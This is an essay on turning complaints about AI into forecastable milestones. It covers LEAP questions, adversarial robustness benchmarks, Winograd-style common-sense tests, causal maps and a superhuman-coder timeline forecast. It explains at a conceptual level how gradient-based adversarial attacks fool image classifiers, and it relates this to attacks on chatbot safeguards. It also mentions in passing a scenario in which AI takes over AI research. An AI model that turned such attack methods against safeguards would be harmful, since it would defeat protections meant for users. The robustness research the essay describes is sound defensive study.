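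An observed event, such as the proof of a famous theorem, often matters in itself and is harder to train for, but someone has to decide whether it has happened. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A solution counts only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that the problem has been solved. If people solved it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable.

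The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. AI helped produce the proof, and software had checked every step. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute called the proof historic but has not awarded the prize. The institute first wants mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

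The effect on the LEAP question depends on what counts as a report of a solution. The institute's statement might be enough, in which case the panel could meet now. Many sceptical forecasters, however, had pointed to the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question required an award, this proof couldn't count before late 2028, and the answer for 2027 would be no. The written criteria mention only a report, so the first reading seems better. But under those criteria the question also resolves to "No" if no credible reports are available, so a slow judge could cause a "No" even though a proof exists. A better rule would name a second judge and a date for that judge to take over.

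The third option is to ask a panel to vote. LEAP's 2026 question on AGI works this way because no benchmark comes close to covering its definition. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. For this question, AGI has arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

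Some of this wording is very good. The definition uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better at working with AI. The cost limit excludes a system that could do an accountant's job for $10 million a year. Other parts are open to interpretation. If panelists take "every" literally, one occupation that AI can't yet do could delay AGI for a decade, and some panelists will probably ignore a single exception while others won't. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different definition, in which AI has to beat "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. The best performer in a profession is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile.

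The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, so the experts' overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. The panel also answered six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

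The result of an expert vote can depend on the panel's make-up. Computer scientists made up 40% of the expert panel in LEAP's first wave and economists 10%, compared with about 30% and 20% in the second. Suppose that 60% of computer scientists, 30% of economists and half of everyone else thought AGI had arrived. Then 52% of the first panel would vote yes, but only 49% of the second would, so the majority would change. For its question about cognitive limitations, the institute plans to reweight the answers if the panel's make-up changes significantly, and a vote this close would need the same rule.

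People also tend to confuse forecasts of how a panel will vote with forecasts of what will happen. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

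*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems instead of using a vote on whether AGI exists. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and identifies long-term memory storage as a particular weakness. Readers can see from the scores which abilities are missing, which they couldn't learn from a vote. But a system with a high total might still be unable to do every non-physical job at an acceptable cost, so the two approaches could give different dates for AGI. The engineer's complaint is narrow enough to settle mostly with a score, and a small panel can deal with disputes over leaked projects or broken checks.

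## Two worked examples: adversarial fragility and lack of common sense

The 40-hour test is hypothetical, but years ago researchers turned two real complaints into numerical tests. One was that image classifiers give wrong answers after tiny changes to a picture, and the other was that AI systems lack common sense. There are now enough results to compare how the two tests worked as milestones.

### How a tiny change can flip an answer

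An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed so that a classifier mislabels it. For instance, a person still sees a horse in the altered picture, but the classifier labels it "dog".

Such changes work because a classifier combines thousands of numbers, and small shifts in all of them can add up. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures that a classifier must sort into ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

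A very simple classifier might multiply each colour value in a picture by a weight, add up the results and label the picture "horse" if the total is above zero. Suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a picture scores 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, by 8/255 (about 0.031) each time. The total falls by about 0.96, to −0.46, so the classifier no longer labels the picture "horse". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.02.

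Real networks are far more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like this for the attack to work. The attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each number. In a common method called projected gradient descent, the attacker moves every number a small step in the direction that increases the error, trims any change that has grown too large, and repeats.

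### Defining robust accuracy

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could simply paste in a picture of a dog. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within this limit:

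robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ min_δ **1**[*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ], with every |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255

Here *n* is the number of test pictures, *x*ᵢ is a picture, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, δ is the list of changes and *f* is the classifier. The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the classifier's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Because of the minimum, a picture counts only if no allowed change produces a wrong answer. Making no change is also allowed, so a model's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

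Nobody can check every allowed change to a picture. Even if changes are limited to whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² combinations, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Testers run the best attacks they have and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true one.

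### Why early scores were too high

Some early defences made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. If a network's output changes in sudden jumps, for instance, the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to change the input, so attacks that rely on it fail. The team that built the defence then reports a high score, which falls when someone tries an attack that doesn't need the gradient. Teams also chose which attacks to run on their own defences, and they had little incentive to find one that worked.

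In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a common test for defences against adversarial examples. It runs four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Some use the model's gradients, while another, Square Attack, changes the input repeatedly and uses only the model's output. Almost all the published defences that researchers tested with AutoAttack scored lower than originally reported.

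RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3% on its CIFAR-10 table, hardly better than the 0.0% of a standard model with no defence.

AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. One defence from 2020 kept 18.5% robust accuracy against it but only 7.4% against a more persistent attack. RobustBench therefore also reports the lowest figure that any known attack has produced. For a few models, researchers can prove that at least a certain share of pictures is safe from every allowed change. One model's true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24%, which its developers proved, and 32.64%, which AutoAttack found. But that model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

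A 2024 model called MeanSparse scores 75.28% against AutoAttack and 73.10% against the best known attack. A question asking whether any model would reach 75% would resolve yes on the first score and no on the second, so a forecaster has to specify which figure counts.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. These were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level) and Something Something v2 (video recognition). About 60 to 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have achieved on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

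| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they had thought 90% likely to contain the answer. Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast, though the forecasters had given that result a reasonable probability.

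The error on MATH depended heavily on the deadline. The forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in a result published the day the forecasts closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

Robust accuracy seems not to have improved in that first year. The best pre-2023 model on RobustBench dates from March 2021, five months before the contest began, and its score of 66.56% matches the June 2022 result. The forecasters may have expected more because scores had risen so fast before then. The oldest defence in the table, from 2018, scores 44.04%, so the best score had risen by more than 7 points a year. The forecasters assumed this rate would slow by about half and predicted 70.4% for 2022, but no model beat that figure until 2023, when one scored 70.69%.

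*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores on the language benchmarks had risen to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. Hypermind's forecasters had updated their predictions in the summer of 2022, after seeing how far off they had been, but their MMLU forecasts were again much too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd did much better.

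His breakdown of the gains helps explain why the benchmarks differed. The MMLU record came from GPT-4, a general-purpose model with no extra training for the test. He guessed that 11 of the 18 points gained on MATH came from GPT-4's larger size, its additional training data and a better balance between the two. Companies had commercial reasons to build such models, and the benchmark scores rose as a by-product. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not benefit in the same way, because it depends mostly on specialised training that few customers pay for.

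When he reviewed the first year, Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly. But the contest's only measure of safety was one image benchmark, which is weak evidence for such a broad contrast.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026 was from 2024. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that all 98 defended models in the table appeared between 2018 and 2024. We can't tell from this whether the problem became too hard or researchers lost interest in it.

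Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the top model, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures and teach the model to classify the altered versions correctly. Attacking each picture in ten steps means every round of training takes about nine times as much computation. The team used 300 million synthetic pictures and more than 10²¹ calculations.

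They also trained smaller models of various sizes and extrapolated from the results. They predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, up to a billion times as many as their best model needed.

People seem to hit the same limit. Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers some of the pictures that had fooled the model and estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%. In roughly one attacked picture in ten, the changes had altered what the picture showed, so that "horse" was no longer a good answer. The study was small, but it suggests that Steinhardt's contest was about right to use 90% as a rough figure for expert performance. A milestone of 98% would have required a model to give the official answer even where a careful person would give a different one.

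It is hard to say when a model might reach 90%. Extending the average pace from 2018 to 2024, about 5 points a year, gives 2027. Extending the pace after March 2021, 2.3 points a year, gives 2031. Neither line fits the two years without a new record. The estimate of 10³⁰ calculations also suggests that reaching 90% will take a new method, which a trend line can't predict.

Robust accuracy also doesn't show how well a defended model classifies unaltered pictures, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use one. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models classify 93.65% of unaltered pictures correctly on average, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model, so a company that adopted one would make many more mistakes on these pictures. Bunzel argues that researchers should always report this gap. A milestone could account for it by requiring, for example, 80% robust accuracy and at least 97%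 accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### How far the measure carries over to language models

The basic idea also applies well to language models, because their attackers look for the worst case too. A developer who reports that a model resisted last year's attacks has shown little about whether it will resist next year's. Testers should therefore look for new attacks on each new defence, as they had to with images.

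Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because adding a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can leave it intact. An attacker seeking dangerous instructions from a chatbot also doesn't have to stay close to any original request. Requests often have no single correct answer, so someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

The attackers' position also differs. Those on RobustBench can usually see the whole model, whereas a member of the public attacking a company's chatbot sees only its replies, and the company can add filters or close the account. But the public has years to try and needs to succeed only once. Bartoldson and colleagues worried that if nobody can defend a classifier of tiny pictures, defending large general-purpose models may be impractical or even impossible. The worry is reasonable, but we can't infer from 73.71%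 on CIFAR-10 how often a chatbot will resist attacks.

### Winograd schemas

Common sense is much harder to define than a limit on pixel changes. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing it with pairs of sentences he named after an example by Terry Winograd. The first sentence of Winograd's pair is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated".

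Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the reader seems to need knowledge of the world, such as that people who fear violence have a reason to refuse a permit. Levesque and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern thought a machine would need such knowledge too.

Levesque designed the pairs so that simple shortcuts would fail. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average. He also excluded pairs that a program could solve from word associations. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus "because it was going so fast" wouldn't qualify, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

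*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of the test. Levesque's first paper had 18 schemas, and Davis wrote most of the rest at about three an hour. The standard versions contain 273 and 285 sentences. That is plenty to distinguish a machine that guesses from a person who scores above 90%, but it covers only a small part of common sense, with just one schema about what one person believes about another's beliefs.

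For years the test looked very hard. The only competition, in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems from published texts, which were easier to collect than schemas. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58%. In 2018 a system that searched for relevant facts and applied hand-written rules reached 57.1% on the 273 sentences, the first better-than-chance result on the full set.

Language models then solved the test with a simpler method. The pronoun is replaced with each candidate ("because the councilmen feared violence", "because the demonstrators feared violence"), and the answer is the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. The first system of this kind scored 63.7% in 2018. In May 2019 a model with some extra training on pronouns reached 72.5%, and in November another model reached 90.1%. People had scored 92.1% on a set of 143 schemas. A forecaster who extended the trend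 from 2010 to 2017 would have predicted almost no progress.

### WinoGrande and statistical shortcuts

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, who reported the November 2019 result in *WinoGrande* (2019), doubted that it meant much. They suspected that models were exploiting patterns in the questions that the question writers hadn't noticed. In one original schema, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be either removed or repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a model can get the answer from word association alone. About 13.5% of the original questions had an association like this.

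Paid online workers wrote 77,000 questions for a harder test, and other workers rejected about a third of them. An algorithm called AFLITE then removed questions with hidden patterns. It used RoBERTa, a language model, to convert each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If at least three-quarters of the classifiers that hadn't trained on a question got it right, the question was a candidate for removal. AFLITE repeated this process until few such questions remained, leaving 12,282 of about 47,000.

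Some of the removed questions had a pattern that is hard to see one sentence at a time. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program can choose the balls by matching tone, without using the meaning of the sentence.

People answered 94% of the remaining questions correctly. The best model scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many WinoGrande questions it had trained on. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the field was probably overestimating machine common sense. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, however, because the best model was a version of RoBERTa, and the researchers had removed the questions that RoBERTa's representation made easy. Training on the new questions raised the score on the original test to 90.1%, which could mean that the model had learned something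 useful or that the two sets shared some hidden patterns.

WinoGrande didn't stay difficult for much longer than the test it replaced. By 2021 the best score was 91.3%. Kocijan and colleagues found that many of its questions weren't real Winograd schemas. One described tables as round and tablecloths as square, then asked which were square. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had also lost their twin, the nearly identical question with the opposite answer. Without these pairs, always picking the nearest noun is no longer guaranteed to score 50%.

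### What the defeated test had measured

Two of the test's designers, Davis and Morgenstern, wrote its history with Kocijan. The designers had wanted a test that was easy for people, simple to score, and an adequate measure of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that it met only the first two aims. The designers had wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun referred to, because people seemed to use it.

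Others had warned the designers. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%. Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would believe a system was intelligent just because it passed. Anyone proposing a milestone should answer that question in writing beforehand. If the answer is no, they still have time to work out what else they would want to see.

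The designers had also considered asking machines to explain their answers, but dropped the idea because nobody knew how to score the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues thought that leaving out explanations might have made the test easier to beat, but that if the test had required them, they would probably have written about how hard the explanations were to score.

High scores on the Winograd test were still a good early sign that language models were about to become much more capable, even though they did not show that machines had common sense. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without any special training on such sentences, so tricks designed for the test can't explain its result. It may have seen some of the answers, since a later study found 58.2% of the original test in one large collection of training text. But memorisation alone would not explain why GPT-3's successors improved at so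 many other things. A milestone can be a useful warning even when experts are right that it doesn't measure what its name suggests.

### Successor tests in 2025 and 2026

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) rewrote WinoGrande questions to put the missing word at the end. Every model tested did worse on the rewritten questions. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and a smaller Gemma 2 model fell from 74% to 68%. A person would find the two versions about equally easy, so the drop suggests the models depended on the original wording. Memorised answers explained little of the models' performance on WinoGrande.

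The scoring may account for part of the drop. For the original questions, the researchers compared how probable the model found the words after the blank. The new version has nothing after the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers themselves, which puts rare or long words at a disadvantage. The largest Gemma 2 model scored only 66% on the original questions in their test, although its developers had reported 83.7%, so how the questions are asked clearly matters a lot. The models were also well behind the best of their time, since GPT-4 had already scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023.

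Other tests from the same period are close to saturation, when top systems score so near a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates them. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes CommonsenseQA as a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, and HellaSwag as a test of identifying the most plausible next sentence. In October 2026, *General Decision Models* (2026) reported that a model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored 91.0% and 93.5% on samples of 200 questions from these tests.

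SimpleBench was meant to stay hard for models as they improved. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page describes it as a test of common-sense reasoning that includes trick questions and situations involving space, time or social cues. Nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%. Claude Fable had reached 81.9% by June 2026. In September its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench Everyday Reasoning Human Baseline*.

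It is less clear whether this counts as beating people. If the nine participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of 3.3 points, which is larger than the model's 2.9-point lead. People also missed about one question in six, a lot for a test of things everyone is supposed to know. Trick questions require careful reading as well as common sense, and a person capable of both can still miss them when tired.

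Researchers could still write new questions that the models failed. *BrainBench* (March 2026) has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, each aimed at a particular kind of mistake. The best of eight leading models got 80.3%, and accuracy in the hardest categories averaged 40%. Researchers also had not settled what any of these tests measure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026) is about whether commonsense benchmarks have predictive validity, meaning that their scores predict performance on anything else.

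### Comparing the two measures

| Test | Early score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (2019) | 92.1% |
| WinoGrande | 79.1% (2019) | 91.3% (2021) | 94% |
| SimpleBench | 41.7% (2024) | 86.6% (2026) | 83.7% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 44.0% (2018) | 73.7% (2024, still the record in 2026) | About 90% |

Each commonsense test went from its early score to roughly human level in about two years or less. This pace is typical of recent benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to be challenging for years are now saturated in months. Robust accuracy closed about two-thirds of the gap to human level in six years and then stopped improving.

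A milestone needs more than a precise definition to last. The scoring of Winograd schemas was precise, and nobody disputed that a model had got 90.1%, but people disputed whether the score meant common sense. The schemas tested whether a model could work out what a pronoun referred to, which was not something researchers had complained that machines did badly. Robust accuracy is precise in a more useful way because it closely resembles the complaint behind it. Researchers complained that small changes could fool a classifier, and the test looks for such changes.

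The two tests also find failures differently. The Winograd test was a fixed list of sentences that anyone could read online, so models could train on them or on thousands of similar ones. A robustness test instead searches for the weaknesses of each new model, and the search improves as researchers invent better attacks. Training on last year's adversarial examples therefore helps only if the model also resists the ones the search finds next.

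Something similar might work for common sense. The organisers could recruit 50 people who say that AI lacks common sense and give each of them an hour with a new model. Each person would try to find an everyday question that the model gets wrong in at least three of five attempts. To keep out riddles, a question would count only if nine out of ten other adults answered it correctly. The score would be the share of the 50 who failed to find a question that counts.

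Such a test would be slow and expensive, and its results would depend on how good the 50 people were at finding questions. They would probably improve with practice, so a score of 60% in 2028 might represent a better model than 60% in 2027. But the people who made the complaint would run the test themselves, so it would be harder for them to say afterwards that it hadn't measured what they were complaining about.

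### Was robust accuracy too narrow?

The main objection to robust accuracy is that it relies on one artificial definition of a small change. The limit of 8/255 applies to each colour value separately. Another common limit restricts the combined size of all the changes, which allows an attacker to alter a few pixels a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across ten models, roughly the accuracy a model loses when the attacker can choose between several limits. A model that scores 66% under one limit might score little more than 40% under the worst of them.

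Many ordinary changes break every one of these limits, such as putting a sticker on a road sign or turning a picture by a few degrees. The turn alters most of the picture's pixels by far more than 8 steps, although a person barely notices. The pictures are also tiny and come from only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the third-placed model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 41.80%.

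The limit excludes many changes that don't alter what a picture shows, but it also allows some that do, so about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. Researchers accepted these flaws because the limit is easy to write down and gives everyone the same test. The designers of the Winograd test similarly accepted pronouns because they were easy to score.

Robust accuracy may have a better reputation than the Winograd test only because no model has beaten it. If a model reached 90% next year, a carmaker would want to know whether it could still read a road sign with a sticker on it, and the score wouldn't show that. A forecaster could add a second condition to the milestone now, such as a test against kinds of change that the developers don't know about in advance. This would make the milestone harder to reach and more expensive to check. The milestone would also be less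 precise, because somebody would have to decide which changes a person ought to be able to ignore.

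## Working out which milestones matter and how far apart they are

If a project turns forty limitations into forty tests, a forecaster has too many to watch. Passing some of the tests would probably make many of the others easier, so it helps to know which tests those are and whether the next milestone is likely to follow within months or decades. Causal maps are a way to work out the order of milestones. A method called "benchmarks and gaps", from a separate project, estimates the time between them.

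### How experts draw a causal map

An arrow from A to B on a causal map means at least that progress on A should enable progress on B, but Cremer and Whittlestone let organisers choose a stricter meaning, such as B being impossible without A. The stricter meaning is easier to test. Suppose an expert draws an arrow from memory to planning, and then a system with a poor memory plans well. That would disprove the arrow under the strict meaning but not necessarily under the looser one, because a better memory might still have improved the planning.

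Experts can each draw a map and then discuss the differences until they have a shared one, or they can draw a single map together and vote when they can't agree. Cremer and Whittlestone preferred to have the whole group draw the map for their example of voter manipulation, because a mediated discussion brings out people's reasons and keeps them from judging matters outside their field. But drawing separate maps prevents a confident first speaker from influencing everyone else's arrows.

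Merging separate maps also removes mistakes. The appendix to Cremer and Whittlestone's paper lists 34 milestones, so a map could have up to 34 × 33 = 1,122 arrows. Suppose five experts each draw about 56 false arrows (5% of the possible ones) and 70% of the real ones. If the organisers keep only the arrows that at least three experts drew, about one false arrow will remain, along with 84% of the real ones. This assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently, but people who have read the same papers will share some mistakes.

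An expert who spent 30 seconds on each possible arrow would need more than nine hours. In practice, people will draw the arrows that come to mind, so a missing arrow may only mean that nobody considered that pair of milestones. With 12 milestones there are 132 possible arrows, which would take just over an hour at 30 seconds each.

Once the map exists, the organisers look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that every path passes through. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary, since watching a false one for a while does less harm than missing a real one. That is sensible up to a point, but a list of 20 canaries out of 34 milestones would hardly help an official decide which ones to watch.

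### The flexible-memory example

Cremer and Whittlestone explained one part of the map they had drawn themselves, as an illustration, in detail. Flexible memory, in their sense, is the ability to store, recognise and retrieve knowledge so that it can be of use in new environments and tasks. One arrow leads to it and five lead away:

- **Compact representations → flexible memory.** Raw experience takes up too much room, so a system has to compress it into something more abstract before storing it.
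- **Flexible memory → reinterpretation.** To revise an old conclusion in the light of new information, a system has to retrieve what it stored and change it.
- **Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data.** When the data keep changing, a system has to correct what it learned from earlier data.
- **Flexible memory → continual learning.** A system that goes on learning for months also has to retrieve and modify what it already knows.
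- **Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments.** These are irregular, complex settings where rewards are unclear or arrive late. A system has to remember what it did long before the reward came, and keep updating its best guess about what works.
- **Flexible memory → analogical reasoning.** To notice that a new situation resembles an old one, a system needs a representation of the old one to compare it with.

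Flexible memory was one of the three candidate canaries because it had five outgoing arrows. But the arrows to dynamic data and continual learning have the same justification, and a coder who had merged those two limitations would have counted four. So whether a milestone looks like a canary depends partly on how finely the coder divided the interview answers.

Another candidate was representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. Disentanglement means separating an observation into its components, such as a ball's colour and shape. Cremer and Whittlestone expected such representations to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The last candidate was positing unobservables, which means using concepts that can't be observed directly, such as number or another person's intentions. They thought this depended on handling abstract concepts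 and was important for causal reasoning.

### Did large language models advance in that order?

The map puts grammar, mathematics and continual learning in roughly the right order. It shows grammar and mathematics depending directly on good representations, while continual learning comes a step later, after flexible memory. Language models wrote grammatical English by 2020, and AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but continual learning has lagged. LEAP's experts also expected more panelists in 2030 to call metacognition and continual learning a serious limitation than to say the same of long-term memory.

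The arrows from flexible memory to analogical reasoning and brittle environments are more doubtful. By 2026, language models could handle many analogies and finish programming tasks that take a person hours, even though experts still listed memory among their weaknesses. If the arrows mean that flexible memory is necessary, they seem to be wrong. A defender of the map could reply that models already have flexible memory, because they can reread everything in their context (the text they are working on) and keep notes in files. A critic could answer that reading a note doesn't count, since it doesn't change what the model has learned. The definition of flexible memory is too loose to settle this dispute, so the order in which the abilities appeared can't show whether the arrows are right. This is a good reason to write a test for each milestone before drawing any arrows.

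Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because if six abilities arrived in random order, flexible memory would come first one time in six.

A larger problem is that the map has no milestone for having much more data and computing power. Developers improved grammar, mathematics and reading comprehension together by training larger models on more text. If Cremer and Whittlestone had included scale, it would have had arrows to most of the other milestones and would probably have been the most useful one to watch. They were unlikely to find it because the interviewers asked what deep learning couldn't do, and developers could already scale it up. Organisers should therefore add inputs such as computing power, data and research staff to the map, even if no expert names them as limitations.

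### How the benchmarks-and-gaps method works

A causal map doesn't show how long the next step will take. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate this time for a single capability, with help from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. They wrote the forecast to support AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

Their target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

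They started from five of the seven machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench and defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person would score with eight hours per task. The median person scored 0.66 in that time. A system that reached 1.5 would still be far from able to do an engineer's job, because the tasks are short, self-contained and scored automatically.

They then listed what such a system would still lack and wrote a milestone for each gap. Each milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds one, so a system can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one. For example, a system that can handle large codebases with clear instructions and automatic tests must then do the same work without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal. On a causal map, the milestones would form a single line, and each would be a bottleneck.

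Finally, the forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. The table gives their medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Gap | What the milestone adds | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, at 80% reliability | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
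| Feedback loops | No ready-made tests, and vague instructions | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
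| Other gaps | Whatever else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| **Sum of medians** | | **43** | **33** | **75** |

### Where the estimates came from

The estimate for time horizon rests on the most data. Lifland guessed that a system that saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about two and a half hours, and that the milestone required one of roughly 90 hours. That is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at three months per doubling, close to the 18 months his simulation gave.

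The feedback estimate was much rougher. Agents working on RE-Bench can check their score at any time, and did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 for human experts. Lifland guessed that taking away this kind of feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because a system that had passed the earlier milestones would have solved much of the problem already. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him. If we treat the ranges as independent 80% intervals of the kind he used elsewhere, the answer is about 0.7 to 27 months. So the upper end depends heavily on how one combines the same guesses.

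The forecasters also disagreed most about feedback. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch argued that if a task takes a person six months, researchers can hardly train an AI to do it in much less time, because they need that long to produce examples or check the results. Lifland and Jurkovic expected skills learned on tasks with clear feedback to carry over to vaguer ones. Researchers could help decide between these views by training a model only on tasks with automatic tests and then measuring how much it improves on tasks without them.

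The forecasters also disagreed about how fast costs would fall. FutureSearch expected the price of a given level of AI performance to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic gave more weight to Epoch AI data showing a median fall of 50-fold a year. A 30-fold cut would take about 18 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one.

For large codebases, Lifland extrapolated from the number of lines of code that models could handle. Schwarz replied that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from changing a few hundred, so the trend may not continue that far. He still endorsed the method, calling it "clever". One of its strengths is that two people who disagree by 32 months can see that 12 of those months come from feedback and 8 from complexity.

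### Why adding medians misleads

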